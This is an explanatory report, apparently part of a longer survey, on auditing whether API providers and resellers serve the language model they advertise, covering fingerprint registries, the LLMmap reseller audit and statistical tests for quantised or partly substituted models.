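Going from one cell to eight more than halves the error rate, but the next 32 cells reduce it by only a third. Some models, such as two versions from one developer, are probably so alike that more questions of this kind don't help much to tell them apart. There is still little reason to send fewer requests, because the 240 in the fourth row cost between a few hundredths of a cent and a few cents, depending on the model.

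If 20% of the endpoints served the wrong model instead of 5%, the full test's flags would be correct 76% of the time.

The regulator could also retest the flagged endpoints. If the second test's errors were independent of the first's, about 43 substitutions and five honest endpoints would still be flagged, and 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. Independence is realistic only for errors caused by chance. If an honest provider's software makes the model's answers unusual, the endpoint will fail the second test for the same reason it failed the first.

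In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a similar test that reports a p-value instead of comparing a distance with a threshold. The p-value estimates how often an honest endpoint would differ from the reference by at least as much as the audited endpoint does. They prompted models to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. With five probes and 250 requests per audit, the test detected most substitutions across 240 pairings of 16 models.

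A p-value makes the false alarm rate explicit but doesn't solve the base-rate problem. At the usual 5% level, the test would flag about 48 of the 950 honest endpoints. Even if it also caught all 50 substitutions, only about half of the flags would be correct.

### Searching the whole database

The regulator who finds an unnamed medical chatbot has to compare its fingerprint with all 165 entries. If the chatbot's model is in the database, each of the 164 wrong entries has on average a 7.3% chance of matching, so the regulator gets about 12 wrong matches, plus the right one if the test doesn't miss it. If the model isn't in the database, the regulator still gets about 12 matches, all of them wrong.

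Reducing the average to one wrong match in every ten searches would require a false accept rate of about 0.06%. A threshold strict enough to achieve that would make the test miss many more of the right models.

The regulator could instead look only at the closest entry. There is always a closest entry, even when the model isn't in the database, so the regulator would still need a way to decide whether it is close enough to count as a match. Richardeau and colleagues had trouble with this step.

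The closest entry can at least suggest a model's origins. Bruckner checked whether each model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family, such as Llama or Mistral. It did for 97 of 163 models, or 59.5%, compared with 18.4% expected by chance. For example, the three nearest neighbours of Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek model, were all DeepSeek models.

Retraining can erase this signal. NVIDIA built Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5 from a Llama model, but its answers were closer to Qwen's than to those of any Llama model in the database. When Chang and colleagues compared weights instead of answers, the Nemotron models built on Llama had no Qwen models among their nearest neighbours. The weights are better evidence of where a model came from, if the regulator can get them.

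### The same model from different providers

In Bruckner's main test, both halves of a model's answers came from the same collection period and the same mix of providers. A real lookup is harder because it compares a service with a reference collected earlier, often from another provider.

Several providers on OpenRouter often run the same model, so Bruckner could measure how much a model's answers differ between providers. Across 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model, the median distance was 0.227, compared with 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models.

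The area under the curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell from 0.971 in the main test to 0.880 across providers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine comparison shows a smaller distance than a randomly chosen comparison between different models. The share of such pairs ranked wrongly therefore rose from about 3% to 12%.

Ten of the 34 pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of comparisons between different models. The typical distance between different models is 0.463, so Bruckner overstates the finding by saying these ten pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do. Only one pair exceeded that distance, Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and at Parasail, which were 0.716 apart. The original GPT-4 differed by 0.392 between Microsoft's Azure and OpenAI, a large gap for two companies that both have official access to the model.

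If all ten pairs had innocent causes, the regulator's results would be much worse. A threshold that misses 5% of substitutions would catch about 48 of the 50 and flag about 279 honest endpoints, so only 15% of the flags would be correct. If some of the ten providers were serving something else, the test was more accurate than that. Bruckner's data aren't enough to determine which is true, and 34 pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

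Providers can change a model's answers in many innocent ways. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, lists quantisation, custom software for particular chips, limits on answer length, and bugs. It compares endpoints with a copy of each model that it runs itself. On a tool-use test, some endpoints for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, while the reference copy scored 37%. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched their reference.

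*Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) gives OpenRouter's view that no provider on the platform has ever intentionally made a model worse. Early benchmarks of gpt-oss-120b showed large gaps between providers, but these had narrowed considerably about a month later as the providers improved their software. OpenRouter earns its money from these providers' services, so it isn't impartial, but the narrowing suggests early software problems more than fraud.

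Paying more doesn't guarantee that a customer gets the original model. According to *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider*, a July 2026 blog post, the most expensive endpoint for Llama 3.3 70B ran a version with 8 bits per weight, while a cheaper one ran the original, with 16.

The post also describes damage to published research. A 2025 paper by Arun Jose at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reported that some models produce unreadable reasoning. When a blogger known as nostalgebraist repeated the work, readability and the models' abilities varied drastically between providers, even when the models appeared to run at the same number of bits. Jose agreed that poor setups had contaminated the results and that the paper didn't support some of its conclusions. An innocent difference between providers mattered as much here as a deliberate substitution would have.

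An audit of one provider's copy of a model may not apply to another's, so a non-match caused by a provider's software can be a useful warning even when the model's name is correct.

### Two names with one fingerprint

Bruckner also found that the test couldn't tell Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, from the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507. The distance between them was 0.141, almost exactly the median distance between two halves of one model's answers.

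Writer has denied any such connection. Its entry in Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* states that Palmyra X5 isn't derived from any other model and has 456 billion weights, nearly twice the 235 billion in the Qwen model's name. The dates also count against a simple copy. Writer launched Palmyra X5 on April 28, 2025, according to Amazon's *Writer releases new adaptive reasoning LLM Palmyra X5 with 1M context window* (2025), while the "2507" in the Qwen model's name indicates a version from July 2025.

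But none of this shows which model the endpoint was running when Bruckner tested it. OpenRouter's listing, *Writer*, gives the model's release date as January 21, 2026, and Writer could have changed the model behind the name by then. Writer openly uses Qwen for other products, including the small models described in its *Announcing Palmyra-mini*.

An undisclosed update is one innocent explanation. Another is that Writer's training data included text written by a Qwen model, although Writer says its synthetic data came from one of its own models. The similarity could also be a coincidence, because Bruckner chose this pair for its closeness from 13,530 possible pairs. Coincidence seems the least likely of the three, since the distance averages over dozens of questions. Writer could settle the matter by letting an outsider compare the two models' weights.

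The match is a problem for a registry whatever its cause. If an auditor had approved Palmyra X5 and enrolled this fingerprint, an endpoint serving the Qwen model under Palmyra's name would pass the check.

### What can make an entry out of date

Bruckner measured how stable the fingerprints were over a short period but not over several months. Other evidence suggests entries could go out of date quickly. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) checked 53 OpenRouter endpoints every day for 23 days with a more sensitive method, and eight showed lasting changes. If changes continued at that rate, half would have changed after about 100 days.

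Some of those changes might be too small to affect a match in Bruckner's test, but at least one was a switch to a different model. The provider Together AI began sending requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to one with 14 billion weights. It announced this in its public changelog, but customers who didn't read it would have seen the same name as before.

A genuine model's answers can also shift during a conversation. Bruckner used only fresh conversations. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) asked models for random numbers midway through long conversations and compared the answers with a reference from fresh ones. The comparison wrongly flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28% of the long conversations and Google's Gemma 3 27B in all of them. The digit Gemma gave most often changed from 3 to 7. The hospital can avoid this error by starting a new conversation for each probe.

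The provider's settings are harder to allow for. Miao and colleagues found that a changed configuration could make their test, which is similar to Bruckner's, reject an unchanged model, though the effect varied from model to model. The FLIPS method depends on such effects. The evidence doesn't support the broad claim made to users of *LLM Fingerprint Verifier*, a free web tool that runs Bruckner's test on any endpoint, that system prompts and quantisation can't erase a model's habits. The auditor would therefore have to enrol the hospital's model with its system prompt in place.

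Rewording the questions might have a similar effect. Bruckner argues that a verifier can ask for a random colour or city in endless ways, which would make the probes hard for a provider to recognise, but did not test whether a new wording gives the same distribution. GPT-4.1 gives reason to doubt that it does, since the JSD between its distributions for the number question and the Chinese translation is 0.17, more than twice the typical difference between two samples of one model's answers to the same question. Rewording a question in the same language may well change the distribution less than translating it does. Until someone measures this, a verifier should enrol every wording it plans to use.

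The database also leaves out models that always reason before they answer. Their answers depend on hidden reasoning as well as the immediate choice of a word, so Bruckner didn't consider them comparable. For the same reason, the study excluded some leading chat models that used about 40 to 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) per visible one-word answer. This is a serious gap because many of the strongest models now reason by default. A registry could enrol them separately, but the 7.3% error rate might not hold for them.

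### Finding a reference to trust

Each entry in Bruckner's database records what OpenRouter's providers served under a model's name at the time. If a provider was already serving the wrong model, the entry is wrong, and that provider will match it at every later check.

For an open model, the auditor can avoid this by downloading the signed weights and fingerprinting the model on its own computers. Artificial Analysis gets its references in much the same way and publishes the full commands so others can repeat the setup. An auditor who also fingerprinted the model at each major provider would know how much variation to expect before accusing a provider.

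For a closed model, the developer's own endpoint is usually the only possible reference, and the auditor has to trust that the developer serves customers the same model. Fingerprinting the model through that endpoint during the examination would cost about 21 cents, which is negligible compared with the cost of an audit.

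## Resold access to models: an audit with a reference database

OpenRouter's customers can see which provider runs a model, but many smaller resellers don't say where their answers come from. These resellers offer GPT, Gemini and other models to people who can't easily buy from the developers because of their location, their payment options or the official price. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers that illegally sell access to leading American models in China. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports more than 10,800 AI relay servers, despite the larger figure in its headline.

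Researchers use these services too. In an audit first posted in March 2026 and later revised, Zhang and colleagues found 17 such resellers in 187 academic papers. Fifteen of the 17 took payment through a private individual's account, and four had closed by the time the team finished writing.

The team audited three of the most popular resellers, which it calls A, E and H. It tested eight models at each (three GPT, three Gemini and two DeepSeek), for a total of 24 endpoints. Reseller E drew on more than 54 suppliers, some of undisclosed origin, so the team chose endpoints that E labelled as coming from the official source.

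### How LLMmap looks up a model

To identify the models, the team used LLMmap, the tool that mistook edited models for their originals in the FLIPS tests. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (*LLMmap*, 2024) designed it for security testers who want to know which model an application uses.

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Many models are trained on text generated by other models, so they can give the wrong name. Upstage's SOLAR-10.7B, for example, gives its name as GPT-3. A system prompt can also tell a model to give any name. But a wrong answer can still help identify a model if that model gives it consistently and other models don't.

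LLMmap therefore needs questions that different models answer differently, but that each model answers similarly whatever its system prompt. Pasquini and colleagues started with about 50 candidates. A program built a set by repeatedly adding the question that most improved accuracy, and stopped at eight. Some ask who created the model or how much data it learned from. One is a dangerous request, included because models word their refusals differently, and another mixes French, English and Spanish.

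The tool then turns the eight answers into a vector, a list of 384 numbers. An existing language tool first converts each question and each answer into 1,024 numbers, and a small neural network combines them all into the vector. Pasquini and colleagues trained this network on pairs of answer sets to give similar vectors for two sets from the same model, collected under different system prompts and temperatures, and dissimilar vectors for sets from different models.

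To enrol a model, the verifier collects answers under several configurations, averages their vectors and stores the result with the model's name. Enrolment doesn't require retraining the network. To look up a service, the verifier computes the service's vector in the same way, measures its distance to every stored vector and returns the name of the nearest match.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, and the database held model X at (1, 5) and model Y at (4, 1). A service at (2, 4) is 1.4 from X and 3.6 from Y, so the lookup returns X.

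In the original tests, LLMmap identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from eight questions, but this version of the tool could choose only among the 42 models it had trained on. The version with a database, which works like a registry, was right 91% of the time for those models and 81% of the time for models added after training. The second figure is more relevant to a registry that keeps growing. When a new model had relatives already in the database, most errors came from mistaking it for one of them.

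The eight questions are public, so a reseller could recognise them. Pasquini and colleagues simulated a service that replaced any answer containing a refusal or the name of the model or its developer, and LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half. Ordinary requests, such as one for a film recommendation, are much harder to recognise. LLMmap's accuracy still reached about 90% with 30 of those.

### What the audit found

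Zhang and colleagues extended the database to 60 models, including the eight they were auditing. They fingerprinted those eight through the developers' own endpoints. They also tested the tool on endpoints where they knew which model was running. It was 96% accurate, with 3% false rejects and 5% false accepts.

Of the 24 resold endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched the wrong entry. Another three (12.5%) matched the right entry but at an unusual distance, more than 1.25 times that of the official endpoint. The remaining ten matched normally. The first version of the paper used a limit of 1.2, which would have moved two of those ten into the unusual group.

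The table lists the 11 wrong matches. The last column shows how far the official endpoint was from its own entry, which gives an idea of the normal distance for that model.

| Advertised model | Reseller | Nearest entry | Distance to nearest entry | Official endpoint's distance to its own entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4 | 20.0 |
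| GPT-5 | A | GLM-4-9B | 20.9 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5 | E | GLM-4-9B | 23.5 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.0 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | E | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1 | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 19.8 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma 2 9B | 23.4 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A | DeepSeek-Chat | 19.0 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | H | DeepSeek-Chat | 22.7 | 17.0 |

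Some of these matches are stronger evidence of substitution than others. The fourth column gives the distance to the nearest entry, so the advertised model's entry is at least that far away. In five rows (both for GPT-5, both for DeepSeek-Chat, and DeepSeek-Reasoner at H), that distance is more than 1.25 times the normal distance, so those endpoints clearly didn't answer like the official ones. In the other six, the endpoint may have been at a normal distance from the advertised model's entry, with another model's entry slightly closer.

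In four rows, the nearest entry is a more expensive model from the same developer. It's hard to see why a reseller would secretly give GPT-5 to customers who had paid for GPT-5-mini, when OpenAI charges five times as much for it. The case of Gemini 2.0 Flash is less clear. Reseller A charged about seven times Google's price for it, enough to make a profit even if it was serving the newer model. Reseller E charged less than Google did. Each reseller might have sent requests for the old model to its successor, or LLMmap might have confused the two related models.

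Random error doesn't explain most of the mismatches. With a false reject rate of 3%, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints should have matched the wrong entry by chance. But that rate comes from the team's own test endpoints, and a reseller might add a system prompt or change settings in ways the team didn't test.

The best-supported cases have evidence beyond the fingerprint match. DeepSeek-Reasoner at reseller A matched DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without reasoning first, and its score on a set of competition maths problems fell sharply. GPT-4o-mini at reseller H matched a small Qwen model and did much worse on the same problems. A second check, Model Equality Testing, agreed with LLMmap in 40 of 54 comparisons.

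The first version of the paper called the fingerprints "direct evidence of deception". The revised version says most of the signals show only that an endpoint is inconsistent with the official one, and don't identify the model behind it. A mismatch doesn't establish that the reseller intended to deceive either, because a reseller with dozens of suppliers may have paid one of them for GPT-5 and received something else.

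### When the model isn't in the database

In the two-number example, suppose a service runs an unenrolled model whose vector is (9, 9). The vector is 8.9 from X and 9.4 from Y, so the lookup returns X again. As with Bruckner's database, the lookup always returns a name because some entry is always nearest.

Something like this may have happened with GPT-5. At resellers A and E, the service sold as GPT-5 was nearest to the entry for GLM-4-9B, a small open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Charging for GPT-5 and serving a model with 9 billion weights would be a serious fraud, but a service running GLM-4-9B would probably have been closer to that entry. The distances were 20.9 and 23.5, while all eight official endpoints were between 11.8 and 20.0 from their own entries.

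The test scores are also evidence that the endpoints weren't running GLM. On the competition maths problems, the two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below official GPT-5, a much smaller gap than Zhang and colleagues would expect from such a small model. They suggest that a substitute may do nearly as well as the original on standard problems. It seems more likely that the endpoints ran a modified GPT-5 or a strong model missing from the database, which had no Claude model newer than version 3.5, for example.

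LLMmap probably also misidentified DeepSeek-Chat at reseller H. It matched the model to Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, at a distance of 23.4. But on 1,273 medical exam questions, the reseller's model scored 72% and the official endpoint scored 73%, and the two were both right or both wrong on 94% of the questions. An unrelated model would be unlikely to agree with the official endpoint that often.

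The lookup here combined the customer's question, whether the endpoint serves GPT-5, with the question of which model it serves instead. The endpoint's distance from GPT-5's entry is good evidence that it answers differently from GPT-5, but the nearest entry may be a poor guide to which model it serves. The relay test by Miao and colleagues checks the advertised model first and searches for a substitute only if that check fails.

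A registry therefore must be able to return "unknown". The simplest rule is to reject any match beyond a fixed distance, but Pasquini and colleagues found this unreliable because the normal distance varies from model to model. In the audit, a limit of 21 would accept GLM-4-9B as the match for reseller A's GPT-5, and a limit of 18 would reject OpenAI's own GPT-4o-mini.

Each entry could have its own limit, as in the team's 1.25 rule. The auditor would record a model's normal distance when enrolling it. Zhang and colleagues report a normal distance for each of the eight models they audited, but not for GLM-4-9B, so we can't tell from their figures whether 20.9 is normal for that model.

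Another approach is to look at all the distances together. A service that is close to one entry and far from the rest is probably that model, while one about equally far from many entries is probably none of them. Pasquini and colleagues trained a classifier on six statistics of the distances, such as the minimum, the mean and the variance. It correctly judged whether a model was in the database 82.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That isn't accurate enough if unregistered models are rare, because most "unknown" results would be false alarms.

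Newer methods do better. *DistDNA* (2026) adds other clues, such as the distance to the second-nearest entry and whether the answers to separate questions point to the same model. It accepted and correctly named registered models in more than twice as many lookups as LLMmap's classifier. *CAPTA* (2026), which identifies the models behind AI agents, enrolled 20 models and kept five out of its database. With a target of rejecting 5% of samples from enrolled models, it recognised 89.9% of samples from unknown models as unknown and correctly identified 94.7% of those from known models.

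Such results depend on which models the testers leave out. A completely new model is easier to recognise as unknown than a close variant of a registered one. FLIPS has to tell apart configurations of the same model. Richardeau and colleagues found that, given one sample from an enrolled configuration and one from an unseen configuration, its score ranked the two correctly only 68% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The testers also need to hold back some unknown models until the final evaluation. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which tests coding agents, uses one group of unknown models to develop its detector and a separate group to evaluate it.

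Pasquini and colleagues treat unregistered models as a special case that mainly arises just after a new model's release. That makes sense for a security tool that tries to include every popular model. A registry of audited systems would contain only the models that someone had paid to examine, so a regulator who looked up an unnamed medical chatbot should expect to get "unknown" often.

### A correct match with a much lower score

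Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the opposite problem. Its nearest entry was the right one at all three resellers, although the distance at reseller A was slightly over the 1.25 limit. A hospital checking the model at E or H would have got an ordinary match.

Yet the model did far worse on the medical exam questions than it did through Google. Zhang and colleagues found a similar drop on 571 legal questions.

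| Gemini 2.5 Flash through | Medical questions correct | Legal questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 84% | 77% |
| Reseller A | 37% | 35% |
| Reseller E | 37% | 35% |
| Reseller H | 37% | 37% |

The resellers didn't degrade every model like this. GPT-5-mini scored 79% on the medical questions through OpenAI and between 78% and 80% through the resellers.

The team suggests that the resellers may have served the real model but switched off or sharply reduced its reasoning to save money. This would barely change the fingerprint, because LLMmap's questions need hardly any reasoning. The explanation is plausible, but the team's data don't fully support it. The resellers' replies to the maths problems varied in length by thousands of tokens, as Google's did. That would be odd if the resellers had switched reasoning off completely.

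The three medical scores were also within one percentage point of each other. Three companies cutting costs independently would probably not get such similar scores. A shared supplier, a default setting in common reselling software, or a problem with how the resellers handled the test requests would explain the similarity better, but only the resellers can say which it was.

Whatever the cause, an auditor's findings about Gemini 2.5 Flash would not have applied to this service. The auditor may have found that the model answers 84% of medical questions correctly, but a hospital that relied on a fingerprint match would have used a service that got nearly two-thirds of them wrong.

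A short exam would have caught this. Suppose the verifier asks 20 random questions from the medical set and requires at least 13 correct answers. A service with 84% accuracy would fail about 1% of the time, and one with 37% accuracy would pass about 1% of the time. The DIB-Bench graders missed most tampering because it left most answers intact, but reseller A gave wrong answers to 58% of the questions that Google's endpoint had answered correctly.

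A registry entry should include the fingerprint, a few of the auditor's test questions, the expected score on them, and how much reasoning the model did during the examination. Like secret probes, the questions would need to be replaced regularly, because a provider that recognised them could turn reasoning back on for those requests.

### Research that relied on resold models

The 187 papers had received more than 5,900 citations between them. If some of their experiments ran on the wrong model, or on a degraded version of the right one, other researchers may have built on results that nobody can reproduce.

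Researchers who tested Gemini 2.5 Flash through one of these resellers might report that the model answers only 37% of medical exam questions correctly, which would be true of the resold service but not of Google's model. The resold endpoints also often behaved differently from the official ones when the team tried to elicit harmful content, so safety researchers could blame a developer for a weakness that a reseller had introduced, or miss one that the official model has.

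Nobody knows how many of the 187 papers have wrong results. The team audited only three of the 17 resellers, between September and December 2025. A reseller can change suppliers at any time, so an endpoint that failed in November may have served the right model when a researcher used it in June. As an illustration, the team calculated that if 30% of the papers had to repeat their experiments, the direct cost would be $115,000 to $140,000, mostly for researchers' time and excluding the cost to everyone who cited the papers.

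Zhang and colleagues didn't name the papers and have been notifying the authors privately. They stress that when most of the papers were written, the risks weren't widely known and no rule required researchers to check an endpoint. In a sample of only 24 endpoints, price had no clear relation to how much accuracy a model lost, so choosing a more expensive reseller probably wouldn't have helped.

The main advice to researchers is to use the developer's own endpoint. Those in countries where that isn't possible could ask a co-author elsewhere to run the requests, or use an open model on their own computers. Anyone who still has to use a reseller should fingerprint the endpoint before starting, and repeat a few of the probes every day or every few thousand requests. They should also publish the endpoint's address, the dates and the raw answers, so others can later check which model probably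 produced them.

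## Detecting small changes: quantised, retrained and partly substituted models

A reseller that answers requests for GPT-5 with another company's model makes a large change. A provider can also save money with smaller changes, such as quantising the registered model or sending only some requests to a cheaper one. It may also retrain the model slightly, for good or bad reasons. Most answers look the same after these smaller changes. LLMmap does little to detect such changes because its designers wanted it to recognise a model despite them.

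### Why small changes take so many questions

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared several models with 8-bit copies of themselves. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3 70B answered 78.2% correctly and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. The much smaller Llama 3 8B answered 62.8% correctly.

Suppose a provider sells the 70B model but serves the 8B one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% false alarm rate, a verifier needs to put about 130 random questions to the service and another 130 or so to a trusted copy. Halving the difference between the models roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. If the provider serves the 8-bit copy instead, the verifier needs about 250,000 questions for each, and MMLU has only 14,042.

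The style of the answers doesn't help detect quantisation either. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit copies, using 10,000 examples per version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, where guessing would give 50%. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier told different models apart about 98% of the time, and models of different sizes in one series about 80% of the time.

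The verifier doesn't know in advance what the provider changed. A difference of a third of a percentage point on MMLU may not matter to the hospital, but a little retraining could change what the model writes about doses without changing its MMLU score.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A test that uses the whole text of each answer needs far fewer answers than one that only marks them right or wrong. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat detection as a two-sample test. The verifier collects one set of answers from the service and one from a reference, using the same prompts and settings. It then measures how different the two sets are and calculates how often a difference at least that large would arise by chance if both came from the same source.

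The calculation uses a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same word or character. Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "the red car" and "the red bus", and the service answers with "the blue car" and "a blue car". The two reference answers agree in two positions, and so do the service's. The four pairs that take one answer from each set agree in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. If both sets came from the same model, answers from different sets would be about as similar as answers within a set, and the MMD would be close to zero.

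To judge whether a value of 2 is unusually high, the verifier shuffles the four answers into new pairs and repeats the calculation. There are two other ways to pair them, and both give −1. The real grouping has the highest value of the three, but that would happen by chance a third of the time, so four answers are too few to show a difference. Hundreds of answers can be shuffled in far more ways. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as high as the real grouping's, the verifier flags the service.

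In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, with about ten answers per snippet from each of the two models being compared. The altered models were quantised copies and copies with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. The test's median power was 77.4%, meaning it flagged a typical altered model about three times in four. It did much worse when the only change was from 32 bits per weight to 16.

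The test also detected retraining. It flagged Llama 3 8B more than half the time after the model had been retrained with one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were all code and the test prompts were encyclopedia text. This helps a verifier, who usually can't guess what a provider retrained the model to do. But as DIB-Bench showed, no such test can detect a change that affects none of the test answers.

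Model Equality Testing uses the reference model's answers and doesn't require access to the model itself, so it also works for closed models. An auditor could put 250 answers in the registry entry, and the hospital could later compare its service's answers with them. If the stored answers come from the same service at an earlier date, the test checks for changes over time.

### Eleven of 31 Llama endpoints

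In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to four Llama models. They compared each endpoint with the weights Meta had published. They lowered the false alarm rate to 1% and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. Each audit cost less than a dollar, even at the most expensive endpoint.

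The test flagged 11 endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's four and two of Groq's. Microsoft's Azure passed every test.

Some of the differences were large. Answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference's, which could be due to a different model or just a different sampling setting. The test measures only how far apart two sets of answers are, so the verifier has to find the reason some other way.

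A flagged service is not necessarily worse. On programming problems, the distance between two versions explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

A pass is also weaker evidence than it looks. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantisation, yet all four of its endpoints passed, so either they ran unquantised weights or the test missed the difference. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says the company didn't see the results before publication. The team also released its software, so sceptics can repeat the audit.

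### Ranking each answer against the reference

Model Equality Testing sends each prompt about ten times, which few ordinary customers do. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that sends each prompt only once, using questions that people had asked ChatGPT.

The verifier collects 100 answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model. It scores each answer by finding every token's rank in the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens, then averaging the natural logarithms of those ranks. Answers with less predictable tokens score higher. An answer whose tokens all rank first scores 0, while one whose four tokens rank 1, 1, 2 and 5 scores (0 + 0 + 0.69 + 1.61)/4 = 0.58.

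Next, the verifier finds where the service's answer ranks among the trusted copy's answers:

r = (number of reference scores below the service's + U × number of ties)/m

Here m is the number of reference answers, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties fairly. Suppose the trusted copy's answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the service's answer scores 0.8. That is higher than three of the four scores, so the answer's rank is 0.75.

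One rank says nothing, but if the service runs the same model, the ranks from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it runs a model that more often picks words the trusted copy finds unlikely, they will bunch near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

In this formula, n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank. With four prompts, perfectly even ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. A service with ranks of 0.15, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9 gets an ω² of 0.02, while one with ranks of 0.5, 0.7, 0.85 and 0.95 gets 0.32. With only four prompts, even a value of 0.32 would occur by chance more than one time in ten, so Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts.

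They compared their test with MMD, giving each test 100 requests to the service. Because a dishonest provider might divert only part of the traffic, they varied the diverted share from 0 to 100% and averaged each test's power over that range. A perfect test would score close to 1, and one that flagged 5% of services at random would score 0.05.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
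| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The rank-based test scored 0.392 on the 4-bit Gemma model, nearly twice MMD's score. A test that caught every provider diverting more than 60% of requests, and none diverting less, would score about the same. On the 8-bit Gemma model, both tests did no better than random flagging. The rank-based test's advantage also depends on the questions, since MMD did slightly better on the 4-bit model with programming tasks (0.170 against 0.136).

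Larger changes were much easier to find. When the team added a hidden system prompt meant to remove a model's restrictions, the rank-based test scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

To score each new answer, the verifier has to run the trusted copy of the model, so stored answers aren't enough. The test therefore works only for models whose weights the verifier has. The hospital could use it for a rented Llama model but not for GPT-5.

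### When the provider diverts only some requests

If a provider sends a share q of requests to a substitute, customers receive a mixture:

P(mixed) = (1 − q) × P(registered) + q × P(substitute)

When the substitute model answers 20% of queries (q = 20%), the frequency of each answer shifts a fifth as much as it would under full substitution, so the verifier needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution.

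Cai and colleagues used Model Equality Testing to look for partial substitution in two 70B Llama models, mixing in answers from 8-bit copies. When 20% of the answers came from the copies, the test flagged the service about as often as it would flag one with no substitution. On smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the 8-bit copy.

That second result is hard to reconcile with the original paper, where the test also detected 8-bit copies well. The near-random scores for the 8-bit Gemma and Mistral models support the second result, although Zhu and colleagues used fewer requests and a lower temperature. A verifier should assume that an audit of a few hundred requests can miss 8-bit quantisation.

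A provider that diverts a fifth of its traffic saves about a fifth as much as one that diverts all of it, so even a test that catches only heavy substitution limits what a dishonest provider can gain. That limit does little to protect the hospital if the diverted fifth includes the summaries of its most complicated patients.

The provider's choice of which requests to divert may not be random. Chauvin and colleagues, in their study of log probabilities, mention that some providers might switch to lighter models at peak times, or serve different versions for different kinds of request. A verifier who tests only at night with short questions would miss both. The verifier can address this by spreading requests over the day and making them resemble the hospital's own notes. Testing long notes separately also helps, because if the provider diverts all of them, no responses from the original model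 will dilute the difference within that group.

The relay test by Miao and colleagues also estimates the share of requests that a reseller diverts. Such an estimate would be more useful to the hospital than a non-match alone, because it would suggest how many past summaries might need rechecking.

### When an honest service varies

A test sensitive enough to detect small changes may also flag ordinary variation in how a provider serves a model. The most obvious test is to check whether the service and a trusted copy give identical answers at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 questions on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and the commercial services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies.

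An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt, partly because a server handles many customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and rounding makes the order matter. If a computer keeps only two significant digits, adding 0.4 to 10 gives 10, and adding another 0.4 gives 10 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 11. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference like this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

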